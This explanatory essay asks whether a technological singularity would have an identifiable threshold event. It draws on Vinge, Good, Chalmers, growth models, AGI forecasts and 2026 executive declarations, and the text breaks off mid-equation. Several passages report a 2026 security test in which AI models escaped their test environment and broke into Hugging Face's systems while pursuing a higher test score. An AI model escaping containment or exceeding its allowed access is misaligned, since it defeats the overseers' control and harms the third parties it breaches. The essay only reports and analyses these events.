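# Whether a Technological Singularity Would Have an Identifiable Threshold Event

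## What is meant by a singularity, and what would count as its threshold event?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which technology changes human affairs so fast, or so deeply, that earlier patterns stop applying. John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of computing, spoke of something like it in the 1950s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the term in the 1980s and wrote the best-known account of the idea in 1993. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide readership with a 2005 book. Most versions begin with artificial intelligence (AI), but writers have also proposed other starting points, such as copying a human mind into a computer or building machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule. It is unclear whether the transition would have an identifiable threshold event, meaning one that people could recognise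 at the time as the start of the singularity.

The answer matters in practice because some plans depend on a signal. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked governments to prepare tools for slowing the most advanced AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary. Such tools are useful only if somebody can tell when to use them. Waiting for a recognisable event is reasonable if one will come, but people who wait will act too late if there is no such event or if nobody notices it until years afterwards.

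Some think the singularity has already begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Elon Musk had posted much the same a few days before, and in May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said humanity was in the "foothills". In October, Clark published a lecture in *Import AI 477* (2026) in which he told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledges that he has a stake in the matter. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) reports that Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, replied that the singularity had not arrived and that Altman did not believe it had either. The article also observes that the disputants share no definition of the term,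 since none exists.

### The senses of the word

Von Neumann's remark comes to us through his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes the passage and takes von Neumann to have meant ordinary progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect. Von Neumann named no threshold event, and the only boundary in his remark is the point at which human affairs stop continuing as before, which comes at the end of the process.

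Vinge himself considers superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, so the threshold in this sense is the creation of the first superhuman mind. He expected such minds to speed up progress, partly by making still greater minds, and said he would be surprised if the first came before 2005 or after 2030. He later explained his choice of word in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and nothing has to become infinite there.

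A sense close to Vinge's defines the singularity by self-improvement. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) describes it as the claim that artificial agents able to improve themselves will rapidly surpass ordinary people's intelligence by orders of magnitude, and argues that its defenders have not supported its assumptions about growth. On this view, the threshold would be the start of self-improvement. That need not coincide with the first machine to surpass people, because a machine might be good at designing AI well before it was good at everything else.

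In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as "a future period" in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and in which people merge with their machines. According to Shivam, he expects human-level machine intelligence around 2029 and the merger of human and machine intelligence around 2045. He ties the later date to machine intelligence far exceeding the combined brainpower of humanity, which he expects by then, and he does not count earlier advances in computing as the singularity. The 2045 date therefore comes from a growth curve and does not depend on a particular invention that year. Kurzweil says explicitly that the curve has no break. Growth rates stay finite throughout, and the change looks like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

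Economists tend to use "singularity" to mean a sharp, measurable acceleration of growth. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) reviews this literature and cites William Nordhaus, who in 2015 treated the singularity as a large speed-up in economic growth, devised tests for it in economic data, and found little sign that it was near. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a new growth regime, comparable to past jumps in growth, in which the world economy would double about every two weeks. The economists' definition does not require a superhuman mind. Its threshold would be a change in the growth trend, and statisticians would need several periods of data to distinguish that change from a good year.

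Bostrom had tried to sort out the senses much earlier. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's concept; thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed, as Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, relates. Bostrom was one of the thirteen, and Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, reprinted his comment with seven others. He found at least three separate claims under the one word:

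- **Verticality**: technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence**: minds arise that greatly exceed human ones.
- **Unpredictability**: beyond some point, nobody on the near side can know what the world will be like.

Bostrom wrote that Vinge seemed to believe that progress would turn vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that the aftermath would be unforeseeable, but it was unclear whether all three belonged to the definition of a singularity. If the first two happened but the aftermath proved foreseeable, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question but thought it worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another. They continued to do so, and at the end of the discussion Hanson gave up trying to focus it, having concluded that Vinge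 meant little more by the word than that big changes will come with superhuman minds.

Bostrom regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. To say that the later world is unpredictable is a very strong claim, because it denies that we can know anything about that world, and anyone who accepted it would have no reason to try to steer the transition. Bostrom thought some things could be predicted. For example, superintelligent beings would probably spread into space at a good fraction of the speed of light, and their makers' values would shape what came after if the makers avoided serious mistakes.

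Each of the three claims implies a different threshold. Superintelligence has the most natural candidate, which is the day the first superintelligent mind begins to work. Verticality has no obvious date, because someone must first decide how steep is steep enough. With unpredictability, the threshold depends on who is predicting, so no single date applies to everyone. Vinge noticed this, and thought that writers of technically careful science fiction had run into an opaque wall across the future before other people felt it.

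The declarations of 2026 mix these senses. Clark uses the term to mean roughly verticality, a pace of scientific and technical progress that people struggle to keep up with. ABC News explained Altman's claim in terms of machines that can improve themselves. Live Science, in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (2026), described a threshold past which humans cannot predict the technology's advance. According to The Week, in *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, complained that the executives making such claims had not defined them. Clark has since offered a definition.

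### Three tests for a threshold event

Under any sense of singularity, a threshold event is one that people can date, that causes the rest of the transition, and that people can recognise when it happens.

To be datable, a threshold event must fit into a window much shorter than the transition it begins. If the transition takes twenty years, an event that takes a week can be dated, even without a precise hour. A development that takes fifteen years is too long to count because it makes up most of the transition.

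Causation is harder to pin down. At a minimum, the transition must not have come when it did without the event, and the rest must follow without a second event of equal weight. A difficulty remains even then. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell on "singular points", where a tiny disturbance decides a large outcome, such as a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside or a spark that sets a great forest alight. The spark determines when the fire starts, but in a forest dry enough to burn, another spark would have done the same a day later, and a forester who wanted to prevent fires would watch the dryness. Such a spark passes the causal test for the timing of the fire but does much less to explain why there was a fire at all. The same may hold for a singularity if ten laboratories are all within a month of the same result.

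Recognition means that people can identify the event from evidence available at the time, before its consequences make it obvious. Vinge doubted that they would. He expected the event to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers who caused it, and he imagined those researchers protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. But a surprised researcher may still understand within the hour what has happened, so surprise does not rule out recognition. Bostrom raises a stronger doubt. In remarks reported by The Week, he compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing returns, and everything looks the same as before. The crossing happens at a definite time and settles the traveller's fate, but the traveller cannot recognise it.

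A threshold event should be distinguished from markers and consequences, which resemble it. A marker shows how far the transition has gone but does not necessarily cause it. Vinge listed several as symptoms, such as machines taking over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster. A consequence is something that the transition produces. If it is spectacular and easy to date, it can be mistaken for the start of the transition, though it proves only that the transition has already begun.

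Much of the evidence behind the recent declarations consists of markers. Clark says that convincing evidence arrived during 2026, citing AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He does not say that any one of these set off the others. The two South African specialists whom TechCentral consulted, Steven Boykey Sidley and Benjamin Rosman, came closer to naming an event. Both accept AI that improves itself as the yardstick, but Sidley believes that this has started and Rosman does not. Their disagreement bears on the recognition test, because either the event has not happened or it has happened and two informed people using the same yardstick disagree about whether it has.

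### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The word "singularity" came from mathematics, so the mathematics might supply a threshold even if the history does not. Whether it does depends first on the kind of growth in question.

A quantity growing exponentially increases by the same percentage in each period, so it doubles at regular intervals. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads that double every few days. They cover less than one percent of a lake when the owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later, a 128-fold increase, they cover all of it. The owner is shocked, although the lilies doubled at the same rate throughout. Kurzweil calls the stage at which such a trend becomes noticeable the "knee" of the curve, but an exponential curve has no inherent knee. The apparent bend depends on the chart's scale, and it moves later when a chart of the same growth extends to a later date.

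Exponential growth also never reaches infinity at any finite date. For that the percentage rate itself must rise as the quantity rises, and rise fast enough. The standard equation is

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

where x is the level of technology or output, a sets the initial pace, and b is the strength of the feedback from the level to its own growth rate. With b = 0 this is exponential growth at rate a. With b above 0 the growth is hyperbolic. Separating the variables and integrating from the starting level x0 gives

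x0^(−b) − x^(−b) = a·b·t

As x grows without limit, x^(−b) shrinks to zero, so x becomes infinite at the finite time

T = 1/(a·b·x0^b)

If a = 0.02, b = 1 and x0 = 1, with time in years, growth starts at 2% a year. The solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.02t), which grows without bound as t approaches 50. The table compares this with steady 2% growth, compounded continuously.

| Year | Level under steady 2% growth | Level under hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth rate, per year |
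|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 | 10% |
| 45 | 2.46 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 | 100% |
| 49.9 | 2.71 | 500 | 1,000% |
| 50 | 2.72 | no finite value | no finite value |

Steady growth takes about 35 years for each doubling. The hyperbolic curve takes 25 years for its first doubling, 12.5 for the second and 6.25 for the third, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. The blow-up date is very sensitive to b. It falls at year 100 when b = 0.5 and at year 500 when b = 0.1, and it moves later without limit as b approaches zero. Some faster-than-exponential growth never blows up. Kendiukhov shows that if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the level, the result is a double exponential, which grows faster than any ordinary exponential but is finite on every date. Kurzweil claims that computing follows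 this pattern.

The hyperbolic curve has no threshold event. The same equation, with the same a and b, holds in year 1 and in year 49. With b = 1, every doubling of the level halves the time that remains, so each stretch of the curve is a compressed copy of the one before it and no point stands out. Year 50 has a date that an observer could in principle calculate at the outset, but nothing that happens in that year causes the growth. The cause, if that is the right word, is that b is above zero, which was true from the beginning. The growth would also be hard to recognize early, because at year 10 the two columns of levels differ by about 2%, which is less than the uncertainty in many economic statistics.

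Real quantities do not become infinite. Kendiukhov treats infinity as an idealisation that signals a change of regime, and one contributor to Hanson's collection remarked that a simple resistive term makes any singularity non-singular. With a ceiling of 1,000 on x, for example, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.02·x²·(1 − x/1,000). The level then follows the old curve almost exactly until shortly before year 50 and flattens out towards the ceiling. It rises fastest when x is about 667, a little after year 50, and then slows. This inflection point has a date, but it marks the end of the acceleration, so it could hardly count as the start of a singularity.

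A mathematical model can still contain a threshold event if its author builds one in, as Kendiukhov does. He distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. The weak kind could come about through slow, steady growth. In his basic model, human engineers improve AI at an exponential rate until it equals them, after which AI takes over the engineering and growth becomes hyperbolic. His illustrative numbers start AI at a hundredth of the human level and double processor performance, his stand-in for intelligence, every 18 months. The handover then comes after about ten years, and intelligence becomes infinite a little over two years later. The handover gives the explosion a cause with a date, but only by assumption, and Kendiukhov allows that hyperbolic growth could begin before AI reaches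 the human level. The handover would also be hard to detect, because his two equations give the same level and speed of growth at that moment and only the acceleration jumps, to twice its former value. An observer with only the growth curve would need measurements from both sides of the handover to find it.

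## Would the first machine smarter than people be the event?

Kendiukhov assumes that AI takes over its own engineering once it reaches the human level. The statistician I. J. Good argued for something close to that assumption decades earlier. He opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though other writers date it to 1965) by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he also argued that building one would set off a runaway.

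### Good's argument

In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good reasons roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
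5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 3 may not hold if a large group built the first ultraintelligent machine. The reasoning is that the machine designs better than the people who built it, so it should be able to build something better than itself. But Good compares the machine with individual people, and a machine built by a laboratory of several hundred could surpass each member and still design less well than the whole group. Running many copies of the machine might make up the difference, but then the hardware for the copies is also part of the cause.

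Step 4 requires the process to repeat. Chalmers makes this explicit in *The Singularity*, where each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. Whether the gains grow or shrink with each generation depends on the strength of self-improvement, which Good does not discuss in this passage.

If the steps hold, the first ultraintelligent machine passes the causal test. However, the argument uses only the machine's ability to design machines, and Good had earlier defined the threshold by that ability alone. In Good (1959), *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the explosion begins when a machine is "good enough" for people to put it to work designing a better one. Such a machine need not outperform anyone at law or diplomacy. If machines reach that level first, the explosion starts before an ultraintelligent machine exists, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be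 a consequence of the transition.

Good also expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine and machines of that kind to design all the later ones, according to the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. If people and machines instead shared the design work for a long period, the change would be harder to date. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

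### Vinge's superhuman minds

Vinge believed that Good had captured the essence of the runaway, but he widened the class of minds that could start it. He named four routes:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could "wake up" as superhuman entities.
- Interfaces between people and computers could become so close that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
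- Biologists could find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence that the event would happen, but it also makes the event harder to date, because some routes have no obvious last step. He groups the networks and the interfaces together as intelligence amplification, which he thought a much easier road than pure AI because it starts from minds that already work. He also noted that its developers mostly do not recognise it as such. Every improvement in people's access to information counts as some increase over natural intelligence, so a user need not become superhuman on any particular day. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard, superhuman intelligence already existed, and no singularity had followed.

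Vinge also distinguishes weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind thinks as people do, only faster. At a million times human speed, the ratio in his example, it would live through a year in about 32 seconds and a thousand years in under nine hours. A strongly superhuman mind would be better in some way that extra speed could not provide. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind running very fast would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's life.

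Weak superhumanity is easy to measure, but it has no natural threshold, because speed is a matter of degree and someone would have to decide whether twice human speed is enough. Strong superhumanity may have a real boundary, like the one between dogs and people. But Vinge admits that it is hard to say what such a mind would be like, and people might be no better at recognising it than dogs are at recognising human insight. He thought the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the singularity, but its arrival would be harder to identify.

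Vinge insisted on superhuman minds because he thought that without them people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed to continue it. The result would look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Vinge was in effect claiming that the singularity requires superhuman minds, and assuming that a lack of intelligence is what limits progress.

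A recent case suggests that people can fall behind in absorbing new results even when machines supply the intelligence. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, generated by an unreleased model, that addressed more than 370 open problems. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that some mathematicians expect to need months or even years to work through and understand the proofs. Vinge could reply that a mind much better than OpenAI's model would also do the absorbing. People would then depend on results that no person had understood, which is closer to his idea of a singularity than to a glut of results.

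Vinge expected a "precipitating event", faster than any earlier technical revolution, with the posthuman era following perhaps a month or two later, or even a day or two. His remarks on hardware help explain why the AI route could end so abruptly. He thought writing the software would involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. The first working program would then have computing power to spare. If networks had spread widely enough by that time, all human artefacts might seem to have suddenly awakened together.

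Vinge argued that no one laboratory's success was essential, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first. On this account, the first superhuman mind determines when the singularity happens, but competition makes it nearly certain that such a mind will appear.

### Passing people one skill at a time

Machines have always been better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Good remarked that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had more imagination, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. The gaps have changed since then, but they remain. The Week reports that Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, say there is "no single ladder" for people and machines to climb, and that AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks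 and is hopeless at others that any child can do. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that AI systems are very good at coding and mathematical proofs but weaker at common-sense reasoning.

Some writers therefore conclude that the singularity is happening piecemeal. In *The Singularity Is Not an Event*, a blog post for the survey company CloudResearch, Robinson argues that it has been under way for decades, one domain at a time. He lists the crossings so far, including chess in 1997, Go in 2016 and the detection of certain cancers in medical images around 2020. The chess and Go matches do well on two of the three tests, since they have exact dates and were widely noticed. But these crossings fail the causal test, because a machine's skill at chess, for example, does not help anyone build a machine that reads scans or proves theorems. Good's argument gives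 a reason to expect that kind of effect only from skill at designing machines.

The date when machines become smarter than people can depend heavily on the criterion. Suppose there are ten equally important skills and machines pass people in one more of them every three years, beginning in year 0. Machines are then smarter than people at something in year 0, at most things in year 15 and at everything in year 27. All three dates are exact, but even an observer who knew every fact about the machines would still have to choose which date to count as the event.

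By year 27, machines have also had 27 years to pull ahead of people in the first skill. A machine that matches people in the last skill would therefore already exceed them by a wide margin in nearly all the others. There might never be a machine that is about as smart as a person, and the first machine to at least match people in every skill might be close to ultraintelligent when it appeared.

If a single missing ability holds back all the others, the day somebody supplies it could be a threshold event. Continual learning may be one such ability. Bostrom said in July 2026 that current systems lack it, so using one is like working with a brilliant, well-educated recruit who is always on the first day of the job. A system that kept what it learned might suddenly become useful in thousands of jobs. But learning on the job can also improve by degrees, with each new model remembering somewhat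 more and for longer, and in that case, again, no single day would mark the change.

### Definitions of AGI and their dates

Most current forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. AGI is usually seen as a step before superintelligence. Definitions of AGI vary so widely that some people think it has already arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said on a podcast in March 2026 that he believed AGI had effectively been achieved, as Shivam reports. Marcus uses a much stricter standard. He and the AI researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks that an AGI should perform at least as well as the best human experts, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

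Forecasters' dates depend heavily on the definition too. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports much later dates for AGI, with a median of 2050 among the institute's expert panel and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. The institute's definition requires a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

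The 22-year spread comes partly from differences between the panels as well as between the definitions. The two Metaculus questions are easier to compare because they come from one site and attract similar numbers of forecasters. Their forecasts are about four years apart. The institute's date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by then that AGI exists. Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), so they would not consider AGI more likely than not until some date after 2050.

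Tests can replace opinions about definitions, but they have a similar problem. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well an AI system can teach itself skills that its training did not cover. People score close to 100%. As of 24 July 2026, the best AI system had scored 30.2%, according to Live Science. On 3 September, the foundation published scores of both 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

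The same model got both scores, which differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it can keep in view. The lower score comes from a standard harness that treats all companies' models alike, and the foundation uses that score for comparisons. The higher score comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

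Astra matched people on this test on 3 September if the harness counts as part of the machine, but remained well short if only the model counts. Vinge's scholar with a workstation raised the same question, since the two together could pass tests that neither could pass alone. Even an undisputed 100% would establish equality on only one kind of puzzle, and someone would still have to argue that the rest of the transition follows from it.

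### The declarations of 2026

The executives who announced the singularity in 2026 did not all mean that machines had become smarter than people. Musk came closest to saying so. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes him saying that AI "is already superhuman at many things". This is probably true, but AI was superhuman at fewer things a decade ago, and "many" falls well short of the "all" in Good's definition.

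Musk's dates are not much help either. Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* reports that he had already posted in January that "2026 is the year of Singularity". He repeated the claim in July in reply to another user's list of recent AI events. *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点*, from the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻, reproduces the list, which includes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old mathematical problem, and an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Every item dates from between April and July, so none can have begun the singularity in January.

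Altman had made a similar claim well before his podcast remark. In 2025 he wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and that takeoff had begun, according to 华尔街见闻. His essay of June that year described only a "larval version" of AI that improves itself, which, Shivam points out, Altman explicitly distinguished from a system that updates its own code with full autonomy. On the podcast he spoke of a moment that he and his colleagues used to discuss over lunch without being serious. His statements describe a process he thinks is under way, not a particular machine or day. Hassabis claimed less, calling current AI agents a dress rehearsal, and his "foothills" metaphor suggests a gradual rise that is still in progress.

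The most exact date comes from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, who told their investors in August 2026 that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st" and that they had been running the company on that basis. Stripe told Kahn what it had seen since January: the number of companies incorporating through its service had more than doubled, new sign-ups had risen by 50% in a year, and the median new customer was earning 50% more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. These figures are interesting as markers, but the Collisons named no event that happened on 1 January, and the start of a year is a convenient place to begin a trend line.

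Shivam reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, objected to the declarations, saying that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Russell pointed to Altman's expectation that AI would be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Marcus, who takes the singularity to require a step beyond AGI, called the claim that AI has passed that point "laughable". He and Musk need not disagree about what any existing system can do, since Musk is asking whether machines surpass people at many things and Marcus is asking whether they surpass people at everything.

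James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman, but because he took the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI had already escaped human control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, replied that the system had pursued the goal of raising its test score throughout, and Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at the same university, blamed poor network security. The attack has a date, and people recognised it within days, but even by Barrat's account it is a marker of a loss of control that had already happened.

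Vinge's version is a harder test of these claims, because he expected the posthuman era within a month or two of the event. On that timescale, the claim that the singularity began in January 2026 has failed. In late November Kahn was describing a boom in one-person firms and a shaken mathematical profession, which are remarkable but not posthuman. The claim holds only if "singularity" is used more loosely, as Clark uses it, to mean very fast progress. Seth thinks people will identify the singularity only in hindsight, and he warns against trusting the feeling of being at a critical point, which is as misleading as Kurzweil's "knee".

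### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to searching for the day machines catch up with people. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), with which both are affiliated, summarises their view that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold and that AI's effects will depend on its slow spread through society. In their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they say they expect AGI to lack the two properties that made the atomic bomb a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project: nobody could doubt whether the bomb had worked, and it changed the world at once.

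"AGI Is Not a Milestone" argues that nobody will be able to tell when a company has built AGI, whichever kind of definition is used. OpenAI's 2018 definition asks for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but whether a system does so depends partly on the world around it. For example, an AI cannot do a medical researcher's job if society refuses to let it run large experiments on patients, and no laboratory test can show in advance what society will allow. Definitions that ask for humanlike understanding are hard to apply because it is difficult to observe what goes on inside a model. Definitions that use benchmark scores encourage companies to build systems that beat the benchmark but may be of little use elsewhere.

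Narayanan and Kapoor's example was o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw marginal progress. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such observers have different kinds of work in mind, and that the gap between general ability and practical usefulness varies greatly between them. The disagreement has continued as models have improved, which supports their point.

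Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, as electricity and computing did, because firms must develop products, retrain staff and reorganise, and governments must adapt the law. On this view, Vinge was right that technological riches would pile up, but wrong that a smarter machine would solve the problem, because institutions would still be slow to absorb them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what its surroundings allow it to do. Because people decide how much power to grant, they see no level of capability at which control must be lost.

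Their argument that people wouldn't recognize the event when it happened is stronger than their argument that it wouldn't cause what follows. They say that people can identify AGI only in retrospect, but an event can be hard to see and still decide what follows, as in Bostrom's comparison with a black hole. The slow spread of AI also weakens Good's argument less than it first appears to. His explosion needs machines that design machines, and that can happen inside a few laboratories before hospitals or law firms change how they work. Slow adoption would then delay the effects on everyone else without preventing the explosion.

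A security test in July 2026 also made capability and power harder to separate. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for the test, and its models found an unknown flaw, escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly agree with Crowcroft that people had designed the environment badly. But the same environment would have held a weaker model, so a system's power depends partly on its capability.

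Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research can speed up without limit, but they concede that they could be wrong, that self-improving AI might bring some abrupt changes, and that early warning systems for it are worth having. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture this risk, because a company might build AGI long before self-improving AI, or build self-improving AI first.

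## Would the event be the point at which AI improves itself?

Skill at AI research is a better candidate for starting a transition than skill at chess or law, because it can be used to build AI that is better at AI research. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list the different definitions of "self-improvement" in use. Some writers count any feedback from AI to its own development. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others require AI to do the work without people. Self-improvement began long ago by the loosest definition but has not yet begun by the strictest. An explosion needs feedback strong enough to speed up growth, so the candidate for a threshold event is the point at which the feedback becomes that strong.

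### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers set out in 2010 what the argument for an explosion requires. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then needs three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
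3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise allows for "defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although Chalmers thinks years would be a reasonable guess for the later steps.

The third premise restates Good's argument, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption and describes several ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%,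 however many generations follow, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

Chalmers also shows that the argument can do without a single quantity called intelligence. It needs some capacity G, perhaps programming ability, that helps a system create systems with more of G and that correlates with the abilities people care about. As in Good's 1959 version, a system below the human level overall could start the process if it had enough G. The argument also does not need a sharp line between machines that surpass people and machines that do not. Without one, Chalmers's series can begin with any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator. The argument could therefore be sound even if nobody could identify the machine that started the explosion.

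He separates all this from a "speed explosion", in which machines become faster without becoming cleverer. In a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave in 1996, computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the workers experience time. Once machines do the work, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Yudkowsky assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, although each starts from a more advanced computer. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, every doubling would take two years, and computing speed would grow at a steady exponential rate.

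### Improvements get harder

In his 1998 reply to Vinge, Hanson argued that improvement tends to get harder because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the value of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, because the design tasks had become harder too. Hanson was responding to people who imagine an engineer that redesigns itself to be 1% smarter and then repeats the task a little faster each time. The engineer's intelligence would reach infinity in a finite time if the task never got harder.

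Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, puts numbers on the objection. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, much as the work in some chemical simulations rises with the square of the problem's size. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The successor would manage only a 19% improvement, and all the gains together would come to a doubling. (Each factor is the square root of the one before: √2 is about 1.41, and √1.41 is about 1.19.)

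This is the same pattern as Chalmers's 10%, 5% and 2.5%. In both examples, each generation makes one improvement and is then replaced by the next. A real laboratory could work longer on a hard problem, and better software would let it run more copies of its AI. Whether progress speeds up depends on how fast the difficulty grows compared with the research effort.

Naam's other example is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. These helped design the next ones, yet the doubling time stayed roughly constant. Much of the work needed human engineers, and better chips did not increase their number.

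AI might differ in that respect, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Clark of Anthropic. They accept that steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required more and more researchers. But they argue that if AI did all the research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

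AI research has its own easy gains, each of which can be found only once, and researchers have already found some of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

### The feedback condition

Economists have a standard way to set the growing difficulty against the growing effort. Let A be the level of AI software and R the research effort. Then

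growth rate of A = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the growth rate, and if λ is 0.5 it adds only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures the strength of Hanson's objection. If β is 1 and the effort stays constant, the growth rate halves each time the software level doubles.

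Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting R = k·A gives

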